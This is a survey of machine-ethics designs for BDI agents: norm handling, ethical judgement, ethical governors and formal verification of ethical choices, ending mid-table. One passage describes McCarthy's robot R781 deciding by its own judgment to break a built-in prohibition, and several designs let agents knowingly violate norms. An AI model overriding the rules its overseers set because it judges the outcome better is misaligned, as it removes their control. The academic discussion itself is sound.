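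Another example is Chisholm's paradox, a standard puzzle about obligations. You ought to help your neighbours. If you help, you ought to tell them you are coming, and if you don't help, you ought not to tell them. You intend not to help. When intentions and obligations have equal priority, BOID produces two answers, and in one you tell the neighbours that you are coming. Broersen accepts only the answer in which you neither help nor say that you will. BOID gives only that answer if intentions take priority over obligations, but this ordering also leads to the drunk driver case.

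He also questions why planning comes after the agent has resolved its conflicts. An agent might give up a desire in favor of an obligation it has no means of meeting. He suggests recording how much control the agent has over each proposition, which would help respect the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Correcting these faults would improve the agent's reasoning, but its moral content would still come from the programmer's rules. Broersen thinks that a rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" is too specific to be a real moral source, since a programmer would need to write one for every situation. An agent could learn its rules from examples instead, but he associates that with moral relativism. He suggests trying an extra component that contains general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but he doesn't say how to formalise fairness or how the component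 would affect the others.

### How later agents adopt and break norms

BOID starts with its obligations already in place. A robot that moves between wards needs to pick up new norms and notice when they apply. Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, extend the BDI cycle to do this. They write a norm as ⟨M, A, E, C, S, R⟩, following earlier work by Natalia Criado and others. For the quiet hours, the parts could be:

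- M, the modality: prohibition (it could also be an obligation or a permission)
- A, the activation condition: it is ten at night
- E, the expiry condition: it is six in the morning
- C, what the norm regulates: driving in the corridor
- S, the sanction for breaking it: a complaint to the robot's operator
- R, the reward for keeping it: none

When the agent receives a norm in a message, it stores the norm without yet accepting it. If the agent believes that A holds and E does not, it creates an active instance of the norm. It then checks the instance against its other active norms and its intentions. An obligation is strongly consistent with them if every plan for meeting it is compatible with them, weakly consistent if at least one plan is, and strongly inconsistent if none is. Suppose the robot must get water to a patient during the quiet hours. The prohibition rules out driving there,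 but the robot can page a nurse, so the obligation is weakly consistent with it.

If the norm passes the checks, the agent adds a desire for C when the norm obliges it to achieve C, or a desire for ¬C when the norm prohibits C. Tufiş and Ganascia thus keep norms in separate stores but let them motivate the agent through its desires. If the norm fails the checks, the agent compares the consequences of following it with those of the alternatives, and may break it.

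They illustrate this with a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot, R781, has a built-in prohibition on loving human babies. A neglected 23-month-old, Travis, will not eat and may die without love. When the robot urges his mother to love him, she tells it to love him itself, and it treats her answer as an obligation. The obligation contradicts the prohibition, so the robot compares loving, feeding and healing Travis with not loving him. It believes that withholding love has worse consequences, so it breaks the prohibition and acts lovingly.

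The mother's order prompts the comparison, but the result depends on the agent's belief about consequences, which a programmer supplied. The agent also assumes that whoever sends it a norm is a trusted authority, so a real robot would need some way to tell an order from an angry remark. Tufiş and Ganascia (2014), in *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model*, report implementing this scenario on Jadex, a BDI platform. They found it hard to say how to evaluate such a design, and a single scenario from fiction is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

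*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) treats compliance as a scheduling problem. In its language, N-2APL, an organisation sends the agent an obligation with a deadline and a sanction. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal, whose priority depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction. For example, an academic who agrees to review papers for a conference goes on a blacklist if the reviews are late. If she can finish only one of two reviews, she does the one with the heavier sanction, even if the other is due first, and in a family emergency she may do neither.

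In N-2APL, one important sanction outweighs any number of less important ones. Alechina and colleagues need this assumption because the agent's reasoning becomes intractable without it. In their version of BOID's types, a social agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and a selfish agent does the opposite. But they also state that the agent acts to avoid sanctions, not to meet obligations. An N-2APL robot would therefore have no reason to keep the quiet hours if nobody penalised it for waking patients.

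Both designs treat a norm as either active or not. Criado, Argente and colleagues use degrees instead in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*. Their example is a firefighter who must abort a rescue when it becomes too risky. He is 0.5 certain that the building is risky, and the norm has a strength of 0.64, based on the opinions of three experts, so it applies to this rescue with a strength of 0.32. He believes he has a 50% chance of surviving if he leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if he stays, and he values both lives equally. A robot could treat a possible allergy in the same graded way instead of ignoring it until somebody confirmed it.

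### Turning a norm into a goal

These designs change the BDI program itself or the language it runs on. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues instead add norms to ordinary BDI programs. They want an agent that can add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, knowingly break the norm, or choose another plan because of it. They found no earlier approach that does all of this on an unmodified platform.

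Their example is a commuter who can walk if work is close enough, drive if she has a car, use a ride-sharing service or take the train. They describe the norm on tickets with a standard five-part format:

| Part of the norm | Ticket norm |
|---|---|
| Attributes (whom it binds) | A passenger on public transport |
| Deontic (must, must not or may) | Must |
| Aim | Have a valid ticket |
| Condition | When riding public transport |
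| Or else | Pay a fine |

The programmer then turns the norm into a goal with three plans:

- Goal: deal with the ticket norm
  - *either* violate it: do nothing (if she is a passenger)
  - *or* comply: buy a ticket (if she is a passenger)
  - *or* note that it does not apply: do nothing (if she is not a passenger)

Next, the programmer links the existing travel plan to this goal at a point where the agent can still comply. The link belongs at the station if only the station sells tickets, but it can come earlier if the agent can buy a ticket online.

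The programmer also labels each plan with "valuings", which are positive or negative assessments of a particular option. Violating the norm has the valuings "possible fine" and "reputation loss", while complying has "ticket cost" and "public good". The train plan takes on the valuings of the norm it triggers, so the agent considers fares and fines before it decides how to travel.

Finally, the programmer states which valuings the agent prefers. While running, the agent may select a plan *p* only if it is one of the best:

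best(p) if and only if there is no applicable plan p′ for the same goal with pref(val(p′), val(p))

Here val(p) is the valuing of *p*, and pref(x, y) means that the agent prefers *x* to *y*. The preferences must not be circular, but they need not be numerical or rank every pair of options. Several plans can therefore be best, and the platform then picks one in its usual way.

In the example, the commuter prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, cheaper ones. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, the train is medium and walking is slow. If she values sustainability, a sustainable option counts as one step faster, so the train ties with driving. Ride-sharing costs 3, driving 2 and a ticket 1. The fine counts as 1.5, which allows for the chance of not being caught. She multiplies the ticket price by a factor *a*, which is below 1 if she likes to support public services.

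| Commuter, if work is too far to walk | Ticket counts as | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't value sustainability, has a car | Not relevant | Drives |
| Values sustainability, *a* = 0.5, no car | 0.5 | Takes the train and buys a ticket |
| Values sustainability, *a* = 2, no car | 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, *a* = 1, has a car that costs less than 1 to run | 1 | Drives |

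Without the norm, the commuter in the last row would take the train, because she would not count the fare or the fine. A program without the norm would also ride without a ticket, but it would have no record of the rule it was breaking. An agent that has the norm can report the violation and give its reason.

Prohibitions on actions are easy to add. For a ban on phone calls on the train, the programmer replaces each call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm's goal and puts the call in the violating plan. Prohibitions on conditions, such as being on the train without a ticket, are harder because they require lookahead, which standard BDI platforms lack. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead forbidding an action that leads to the condition, such as boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two prohibitions are not equivalent. A passenger who boards with a ticket and then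 loses it violates only the original prohibition.

This limit matters for ethics because many moral prohibitions apply to states of affairs rather than particular actions. For example, a hospital patient must not receive a double dose, whatever combination of deliveries, nurses and robots would cause it. Banning individual actions protects patients only against the combinations that the programmer thought of.

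Winikoff and colleagues published working code and showed that they could add a norm on concession cards with few changes to the existing program. They have not yet tried the method on a larger system or measured how much it slows an agent.

### Is weighing a fine against a fare ethics or prudence?

A commuter who buys a ticket because buying one costs her 1 and not buying one costs her 1.5 is being prudent. The norm matters to her only as a source of fines, so she may comply for years and stop as soon as inspections end. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), other norm-aware agents also decide whether to comply by comparing expected utilities that include sanctions and incentives.

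Winikoff and colleagues can reply that their agents need not consider only money. People who buy tickets also get a sense of being good citizens and avoid the embarrassment of getting caught, and the valuings for public good and reputation represent this. But reputation has no effect in their example, because the preferences they define cover only speed, cost and sustainability. Even if reputation did have an effect, concern about what other people think would still be prudence.

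Public good is a better candidate for a moral reason, and it does change the choice, but in the example it does so only by making the ticket seem cheaper. If inspections became so rare that the fine counted as 0.4, the public-spirited commuter, for whom the ticket counts as 0.5, would ride without paying. A commuter with *a* = 1, who gives the public good no extra weight, buys a ticket as long as the fine counts as 1.5. The problem is these particular preferences, since the method would also let a programmer write a preference for buying a ticket regardless of the fine.

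A norm of the kind these programs use comes from some authority, applies to certain agents and usually has a penalty attached, whereas a moral reason doesn't depend on anyone having issued a rule. The patients' need for sleep counted against driving at night even before the hospital banned it. Some norms are also bad, such as a rule that forbids staff to report mistakes, and good norms can have justified exceptions. Winikoff and colleagues mention people who broke a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families. To decide whether those people acted rightly, we would ask how much their families needed them and whom they put at risk, not how large the fine was.

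Some designs now separate these questions. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated societies of agents, uses separate prompts to estimate how strongly an agent thinks others expect it to follow a rule, to estimate what it would gain by breaking the rule, and to judge whether the situation justifies breaking it. An agent could therefore conclude that it would benefit from running a red light but that nothing justifies doing so. The separation is useful, but a poor standard for what counts as justified will still produce poor judgments.

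Obligations are worth storing separately because the agent can then recognise a demand, break it knowingly and drop it when the authority repeals it. Storing them separately does not determine which demands deserve obedience. Broersen asked in his talk whether we can build agents only for legal contexts and not for ethical ones. The answer seems to be yes for designs that decide by sanctions alone. If Mr Hale urgently needs his tablets at midnight, the robot can look up the rule against driving and the penalty for breaking it, but it needs some principle for judging whether his need outweighs the other patients' sleep.

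## How does an agent judge an action by stated moral principles?

The care robot needs a moral principle to weigh Mr Hale's need for his tablets against the other patients' sleep. Two designs for BDI agents keep moral principles separate from the agent's task and give the agent a fixed procedure for applying them. One design runs the whole procedure in one agent, and the other divides it among several.

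### From good actions to right ones

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a distinction in moral philosophy. A theory of the good classifies actions as good or bad. A theory of the right determines which action is acceptable once the agent also considers what it wants and what it can do. Their example is a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad by ordinary moral rules, but some philosophers consider it acceptable in this case.

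Their judgement process has four stages:

1. Awareness: the agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. Evaluation: it works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which ones it is able to carry out.
3. Goodness: it labels actions as moral or immoral, using its moral values and rules.
4. Rightness: it applies its ethical principles to the results of the earlier stages and selects the right action.

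The goodness stage uses two kinds of knowledge. A "value support" records that an action promotes a value in a certain situation. For example, giving something to a poor agent α promotes generosity:

⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

A moral rule attaches a label, such as "moral", to an action or a value. If a rule labels generosity as moral, it covers every action that promotes generosity, including actions that a programmer adds later. Labels can have degrees and can depend on the situation, as in the rule that being honest with a liar is "quite good". Cointe and colleagues can represent virtue ethics with general rules about values, duties with specific rules about actions, and consequentialism with rules about results.

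An ethical principle takes an action and what the agent knows about the action's feasibility, desirability and morality, and returns true or false. A single principle may return the same answer for two options. Cointe and colleagues define this as a dilemma, so they give the agent several principles in order of preference.

### A murderer at the door

Boissier and colleagues apply the process to a case that Benjamin Constant raised against Immanuel Kant's view that lying is always wrong. A man is hiding in his friend's house from a murderer. The murderer asks the friend where the man is, and threatens to kill the friend if he doesn't cooperate.

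At the awareness stage, the friend knows where the man is and wants to avoid trouble with the murderer. At the evaluation stage, he finds that he can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and that only telling the truth would satisfy his desire. He has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie". Telling the truth breaks the first, lying breaks the second, and refusing breaks neither. He then applies three principles, shown here with the most preferred on the left:

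| Action | Double effect permits it | No moral rule forbids it | It is possible, and a moral rule or desire favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Double effect rules out the lie but leaves telling the truth and refusing tied, so the friend applies the second principle, which favours refusing. If the program had no rule for breaking ties, it would classify both options as right.

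The order of the principles makes no difference here, because refusing satisfies all of them. Suppose the friend cannot refuse, because the murderer would treat silence as an answer. Telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying satisfies, and double effect as well. So the friend betrays the man however he orders the principles, which is the conclusion Constant found absurd. To avoid it, the programmer would have to add a principle or change the verdict of double effect. Boissier and colleagues state that verdict but do not derive it.

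The order of the principles does matter in their other example, a working program about Robin Hood. Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. His favourite principle selects actions that are possible, desired and moral, but no action is all three. His next principle selects actions that are possible and moral even though he doesn't desire them, as long as nothing about them is immoral. Paul is the only poor person, so Robin gives to Paul.

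If nobody were poor, Robin would apply his third principle, which accepts any action that is possible, desired and not immoral. Courting Marian and robbing Prince John would then be equally right, because nothing in the program makes it immoral to rob the rich. By the program's definitions, Robin's gift makes Paul rich, and Robin wants to steal from anyone rich. If he judged his options again after the gift, he could rob Paul. Cointe and colleagues simplify the process by judging single actions over the short term, so the process does not detect that one right action would undo another.

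### Judging someone else's conduct

An agent can use the same process to judge other agents, for example to decide which ones to work with. Because the process keeps moral knowledge separate from the steps that apply it, the judging agent can replace its own beliefs, rules or principles with those it attributes to the other agent. Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, calls a judgement blind if the judging agent uses only its own mental states, partly informed if it uses some of the other agent's, and fully informed if it uses all of them.

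Suppose the care robot sees a second robot driving along the corridor at midnight. In a blind judgement, the care robot knows of no emergency and condemns the trip. If it then learns that the second robot believed Mr Hale was in severe pain, it may combine this belief with its own principles and conclude that the trip was right. In a fully informed judgement, it would also use the second robot's values, moral rules and principles.

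More information about another agent's mind can correct a factual mistake, but a fully informed judgement tests whether the other agent acted rightly by its own standards. A robot that put its schedule above every patient's welfare could pass that test. To decide whether to trust the second robot with patients, the care robot should use that robot's beliefs but apply its own principles. It also needs a reliable source for those beliefs, since the second robot could misreport them.

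The judge can combine its verdicts on another agent over a period into an "image" of that agent, a number from 0 to 1. In Bonnet's illustration, an agent whose image is below 0.4 is faulty and one whose image is above 0.6 conforms to the judge's standards. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* uses such images to guide cooperation. Bonnet treats building trust as an action that the agent can also judge morally. A forgiving agent considers only recent conduct, while an intransigent one trusts only agents whose behaviour it judges ethical. He asks whether it is moral to be intransigent towards agents on which human lives depend.

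### Ethical traders on a simulated market

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier tested the process with Jason agents that traded shares on a simulated market. For each asset, ten agents placed random orders to imitate real market noise. Eight other agents speculated without ethics, and two used the judgement process. Each began with a random portfolio worth about €500.

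The speculators bought a share when its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its average over the last 40, and otherwise sold it. They reversed this rule when the price moved unusually far from its recent average. The ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable. Their programming also included environmental values and the facts that the energy company EDF produced nuclear power and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, had an environmental label.

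According to their value supports, trading EDF shares went against promoting renewable energy but helped to fight climate change. The trade was therefore both moral and immoral. The agents had three principles, in this order:

1. Make a trade that is possible, moral, not immoral and desirable.
2. Make a trade that is possible, not immoral and desirable.
3. Make a trade that is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

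All three principles exclude anything immoral, so the agents never traded EDF. They traded Legrand most often, because it was the only share whose trades satisfied the first principle. When no moral trade was available, they bought and sold other shares for profit.

The moral rules affected the agents' choices but didn't produce sensible ethical investing. An investor who objects to nuclear power would normally want to sell her EDF shares. These agents kept theirs because the rule made it immoral to trade the shares but not to own them. Selling Legrand shares also counted as moral, so an agent could satisfy its favourite principle by selling its stake in the company it approved of.

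Cointe and colleagues recorded Legrand's price and trading volume and followed the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they considered representative. They did not measure how much profit the agents gave up or how a larger number of ethical agents would affect the market.

### A governor made of several agents

The ethical agents on the market combined every moral consideration into one set of labels. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposes a separate reasoner for each consideration, because different considerations need different evidence. A robot can simulate people's movements to check whether they are safe, but to respect their privacy it may need rules about who is allowed to know what. An "arbiter" then decides between the reasoners' recommendations.

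Cardoso, Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher turn this proposal into a general ethical governor in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea of a governor, which he designed to veto targets that an autonomous weapon could not lawfully attack. The BDI version consists of ordinary Jason agents that exchange messages. An execution agent requests a decision and carries it out, evidential reasoners suggest actions, and an arbiter chooses among the suggestions. The messaging code is the same in every application. A developer adds the reasoners' plans and decides which actions need ethical approval.

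In their first application, a person walks around a grid in which some squares are radioactive, and a robot tries to protect her. A safety reasoner wants the robot near enough to warn her. An autonomy reasoner wants it to leave her alone, especially if it has been close to her for more than three steps in a row, which counts as annoying her. Suppose the robot has followed her for several steps and has just dropped back, so she is still annoyed, and she is now approaching a highly radioactive square. The decision goes as follows:

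1. The execution agent sends both reasoners a request, which each receives as a new goal.
2. The safety reasoner selects a plan whose context condition says that the person is in danger and the robot is not nearby. It suggests moving towards her and gives this a score of 3.
3. The autonomy reasoner selects a plan for when the robot is not nearby and the person is annoyed. It suggests staying put, also with a score of 3.
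4. The arbiter waits for both replies and multiplies each score by the weight of its reasoner. Safety has a weight of 1.2 and autonomy a weight of 1, so moving scores 3.6 and staying scores 3.
5. The arbiter sends "move towards the person" to the execution agent, which carries it out.

If autonomy had a weight of 1.3, staying put would score 3.9 and the robot would stay away from her. If both weights were 1, the suggestions would tie, and the arbiter would keep the one it examined first because it switches only to a higher-scoring suggestion. The governor could not then report a moral reason for its decision.

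Cardoso and colleagues simulated 200 steps for each of several pairs of weights. When they gave autonomy more weight, the person entered more radioactive squares. When they gave safety more weight, the robot annoyed her more often but did not reduce her exposure, because warnings already had high scores. A developer could use such a result to reject a setting that only looks safer. The person was a simple program, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would react to the robot.

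The second application is a smart home that detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. The reasoners mark their suggestions "yes", "no" or "maybe" instead of scoring them. The arbiter forwards every suggestion marked "yes". If there are none, it chooses the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner, in the order safety, law, privacy and reliability. In the published run, only the privacy reasoner marks its suggestion "yes", so the house warns the teenager.

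The reasoners could easily disagree. If the house detects smoke for the first time while the parents are at home, the privacy reasoner returns "yes" for warning the teenager and the safety reasoner returns "yes" for warning the parents. The arbiter forwards both suggestions to the execution agent, which takes whichever comes first in the list. The ranking of safety above privacy has no effect here, because the arbiter uses it only for suggestions marked "maybe". Cardoso and colleagues note that a developer could replace this rule with a more elaborate one.

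A deeper problem in both applications is that each reasoner scores only its own suggestion. The privacy reasoner cannot give a low score to telling the parents, and the autonomy reasoner never scores following the person. Suppose one action would be fairly good for both safety and autonomy, while another would be slightly safer but very intrusive. With equal weights, the arbiter would choose the intrusive one, because only the safety reasoner would have scored it. To look for a reasonable compromise, the arbiter would need every reasoner to score every option.

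### Working out verdicts from causes

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) describes a logic program that contains four models and does not use BDI. An action model simulates what happens after each action, and a causal model identifies which events led to which. A model of the Good then evaluates the events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible.

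Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a terrible disease. Of every 100 patients who take a treatment, some recover, some die and the rest stay as they are. One treatment, Gamma, cures the most patients, but 30 of them recover only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total if helping people is good | Total if respecting the right to life is good |
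|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the Good means helping people, each cure counts for the treatment and each death counts against it. Act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the best total outcome, therefore permits only Gamma. If the Good means respecting the right to life, patients whose condition doesn't change also count in a treatment's favour, because the treatment has not violated their right. Act utilitarianism then permits only Alpha. Berreby and colleagues can replace one account of the Good with the other without rewriting the rest of the program.

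Double effect forbids Gamma under both accounts. In Gamma's causal chain, deaths lead to cures, and the program infers from this that Gamma uses some patients as a means to save others, so nobody has to specify it. By contrast, Boissier and colleagues simply state that double effect permits telling the murderer the truth.

However, the framework assesses actions but does not choose one. It applies eight principles to the three treatments, with conflicting results. A ban on killing forbids all three, while a rule against purely harmful actions permits them all. A doctor who wanted advice would still have to decide which principle to follow. Berreby and colleagues also leave modelling the agent's desires for future work, so their program could not represent a case where Robin gives to Paul but would rather court Marian.

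### Where the moral knowledge comes from

All three designs need a person to supply moral knowledge, but they use it differently:

| | Judgement process | BDI governor | Berreby's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person writes | Value supports, moral rules and ordered principles | Each reasoner's plans, plus scores and weights or ranks | Accounts of the Good and the Right, with weights |
| What happens in a conflict | A preferred principle prevails; ties can remain | The highest weighted score or the first "yes" wins | Each principle gives its own verdict |
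| How to add a consideration | Add value supports and rules | Add a reasoner | Add a value or right and its weight |

Cointe and colleagues hope that separating values, rules and principles will let people who aren't AI specialists configure an agent. But adding a consideration does not guarantee that it will affect the agent's choices. In the market experiment, the fight against climate change gave the agents a reason to approve of EDF, but that reason could never change what they chose while any trade with an immoral aspect was forbidden.

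Adding a reasoner to the governor takes little effort, because the arbiter waits for as many replies as there are reasoners. The developer still has to make the new reasoner's scores comparable with the existing ones. If a privacy reasoner gives 3 to a minor embarrassment and the safety reasoner gives 3 to serious radiation, the arbiter will treat the two as equally important.

An agent may also need to apply different considerations when its surroundings change. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose a reasoning cycle that imports information about the current context in logical form. A care robot could then use different rules when it moved from a ward to a patient's home, provided someone had written both sets.

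### Has the programmer already done the deliberating?

Broersen's objection that the programmer is the real moral source also applies to these programs, most easily to the smart home. Its developers decided that the safety reasoner should recommend telling the parents if they are at home, so the program does not have to work out what a teenager and her parents owe each other.

Berreby and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work. In one system, a programmer had to label a particular action as intentional killing before a rule could forbid it. They want to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself", and their causal model partly does this. The program can derive that a treatment uses patients as a means even if the programmer hadn't noticed. But the programmer still defines what is good, specifies each treatment's aim and decides how much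 each group of people matters.

The designers of the BDI systems mostly accept the objection. Bonnet calls the result "a simulation of ethics" and says that programming an agent to be ethical doesn't make it ethical. In his view, a human observer judges whether the agent's decisions are ethically sound. Cardoso and colleagues leave moral responsibility with the people who commission, design and build the machine. They claim only that the program sometimes refers to right and wrong when it chooses.

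This reply is reasonable, but it includes an unnecessary concession. A person can write general principles without knowing what they imply in every case, and a program that works out the implications is doing some of the deliberation. For instance, nobody wrote a rule telling Robin to give to Paul. The program derived that answer from facts about Paul, a moral rule and an order of principles. The smart home has much less to work out, because its developers wrote recommendations for particular situations.

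None of the programs can question their own principles, as people sometimes do when they deliberate about morality. A person whose principles required him to tell a murderer where his friend was hiding would have good reason to doubt them. An agent with the same principles would select the betrayal as the right action, because its judgement process has no stage for questioning them.

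## What can be proved about an ethical agent's choices?

An agent that cannot question its principles might still fail to follow them, because its program may contain a mistake. Testing finds some mistakes, but only in the situations that somebody tries. Model checking automatically searches every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach. If the search finishes, it either confirms that a stated property always holds or returns a run that violates it.

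### Checking every run of a program

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the care robot could ever offer Mr Hale tablets it believes he is allergic to. A model checker runs the robot's program until the program needs a fact from outside, such as whether the corridor is blocked. The checker supplies one answer and continues until the run ends or reaches a state it has already examined. It then goes back to the last point where a different answer was possible and tries that answer.

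In one run that the model checker explores, a report of the allergy arrives while the robot is driving to room 4, too late for a context condition to stop the delivery. The checker returns this run as a counterexample, and the developer can see which plan to change.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a tool that does this for BDI programs, called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It reads the program's own stores of beliefs, goals and intentions. A developer can therefore ask what the agent believed and intended when it acted, which a record of its movements would not reveal. Properties for AJPF combine a logic of time with symbols for these attitudes and for actions. A property for a smart home looks like this:

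□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here B stands for a belief and D for an attempted action, while □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") are as before. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The property sets no time limit, so an agent that waited an hour before trying would satisfy it. It also doesn't require the agent to act if the house is on fire but the agent doesn't believe it is.

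Fisher and his co-authors check an agent's choices rather than their results, because nobody has a precise model of the real world and so nobody can prove what an action will bring about. The decision-making part of the system is easier to search because it usually receives simple facts, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, instead of exact measurements. A proof can establish that the agent never selects an option it believes to be unsafe, so any harm that still occurs is caused by something the agent did not foresee.

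### How ETHAN finds the least bad plan

An early attempt to prove something of this kind about an ethical policy used ETHAN, an agent that controls a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented a prototype in 2013 in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. ETHAN's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots obey, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. The agent reasons about ethics only if it has no plan for its goal, or if the plans it has tried don't seem to be working.

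ETHAN detects the second problem by recording each plan it tries for a goal and not using it again for that goal. When no untried plans remain, it sends the goal and a list of relevant ethical concerns to an external planner. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. ETHAN does not send the agent's ranking of those concerns, because the designers preferred to keep the aircraft's policy private. In the prototype, stand-ins for the planners returned answers that the designers had written for each scenario.

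A broad concern such as "do not harm people" is too vague for labelling plans, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore write concrete concerns for each phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people" while the aircraft lines up for take-off. An ethical policy ranks each concrete concern, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

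ETHAN compares two plans at the highest rank first and prefers the one with fewer violations there. If they tie, it moves down to the next rank. Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and can land either on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both options risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

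In the scenario that the designers verified, an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so ETHAN turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. ETHAN has now used its only plan for avoiding a collision, and the planner offers three more:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Obey the rule to turn right (2) |
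| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | Do not collide with aircraft (4); do not collide with objects on the ground (3); stay above 500 feet (2) |

ETHAN turns left, because the worst violation this risks has rank 2. The intruder matches the turn. The worst violation that each remaining plan risks has rank 4, but the emergency landing also risks violations of ranks 3 and 2, so ETHAN returns to base and escapes.

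Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check what would happen if the intruder appeared or disappeared at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. They verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for objects on the ground is:

□(B(concern(*ground*)) → B(others_violate([*ground*, *aircraft*])))

Whenever the agent believes that its selected plan might hit something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan might do the same or hit an aircraft. The other properties follow the same pattern. The agent selects a plan that it believes may violate a concern only if it believes the untried plans risk something at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

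The four properties do not fully capture the policy. They would also hold for an agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues state that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. They call the work preliminary, partly because they had to give the agent extra beliefs just so that AJPF could check the properties. They also leave open how well the method scales.

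Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim to show in a later, longer article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The prototype's policy records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how severe or likely the violation would be. A remote chance of hitting a person therefore counts the same as a near certainty. ETHAN also consults the policy only when its ordinary plans have failed, so if a lawful plan endangered somebody, ETHAN would carry it out without comparing it to any other plan.

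### From the consequence engine to a robot that steps in

ETHAN's planner supplied its predictions as labels. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes robots that predict consequences themselves. It starts from a "consequence engine" that the roboticist Alan Winfield had built with two colleagues. The engine simulates each action open to a robot and checks what would happen to the robot and to people nearby. In one example, an outcome scores 0 if a person is safe, 4 if she is in a collision and 10 if she falls into a hole. If the actions differ in how safe they leave her, the robot takes the safest one for her, even if that means colliding with her.

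Winfield's group tested the engine on small robots called e-pucks, with other e-pucks playing the humans. When one "human" headed for a hole, the robot running the engine diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check and replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that no human fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove the narrower result that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

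A second model checker, PRISM, calculated probabilities for the grid. The first human never fell into the hole, and the second fell in about 72% of the time. These figures differ greatly from the e-puck results, mainly because the grid was crude. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. A proof about the grid therefore does not reliably predict what a physical robot would do.

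Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions and let AJPF attach any combination of four bad outcomes to each, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine selected an action it predicted would leave a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions. This result does not depend on a particular environment, but it no longer shows whether anyone is rescued.

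Bremner and colleagues put a similar engine on physical robots and replaced its total score with rules in a BDI program. A total score is hard for people to interpret, and arbitrary numbers can give a model checker infinitely many states to search. Their "ethical layer" reviews the robot's next task about once a second:

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes places to go.
2. A simulator predicts the paths of the robot and the human. It measures how close each would come to danger and how close the robot would get to its objective.
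3. If every proposal would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.
4. The BDI program compares the tasks and selects the best one.
5. A recorder logs the beliefs, measurements and comparisons behind the choice.

The comparison applies the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in order of priority, so the robot must first protect humans from harm, then obey orders, then protect itself. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but acknowledge the laws' shortcomings. A difference between two tasks counts only if at least one of them crosses a threshold, so choosing the threshold is part of setting the ethical policy. For instance, if both tasks keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger, the robot treats them as equally safe and goes on to the next law.

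In the trials, two small humanoid NAO robots shared an arena with a dangerous object and a safe one. One robot played the human, and the other had the ethical layer and walked about twice as fast.

| Where the "human" is going | The robot's goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The dangerous object, by its own choice | Goes to the safe object instead |
| Nowhere | The dangerous object, on the human's orders | Obeys |
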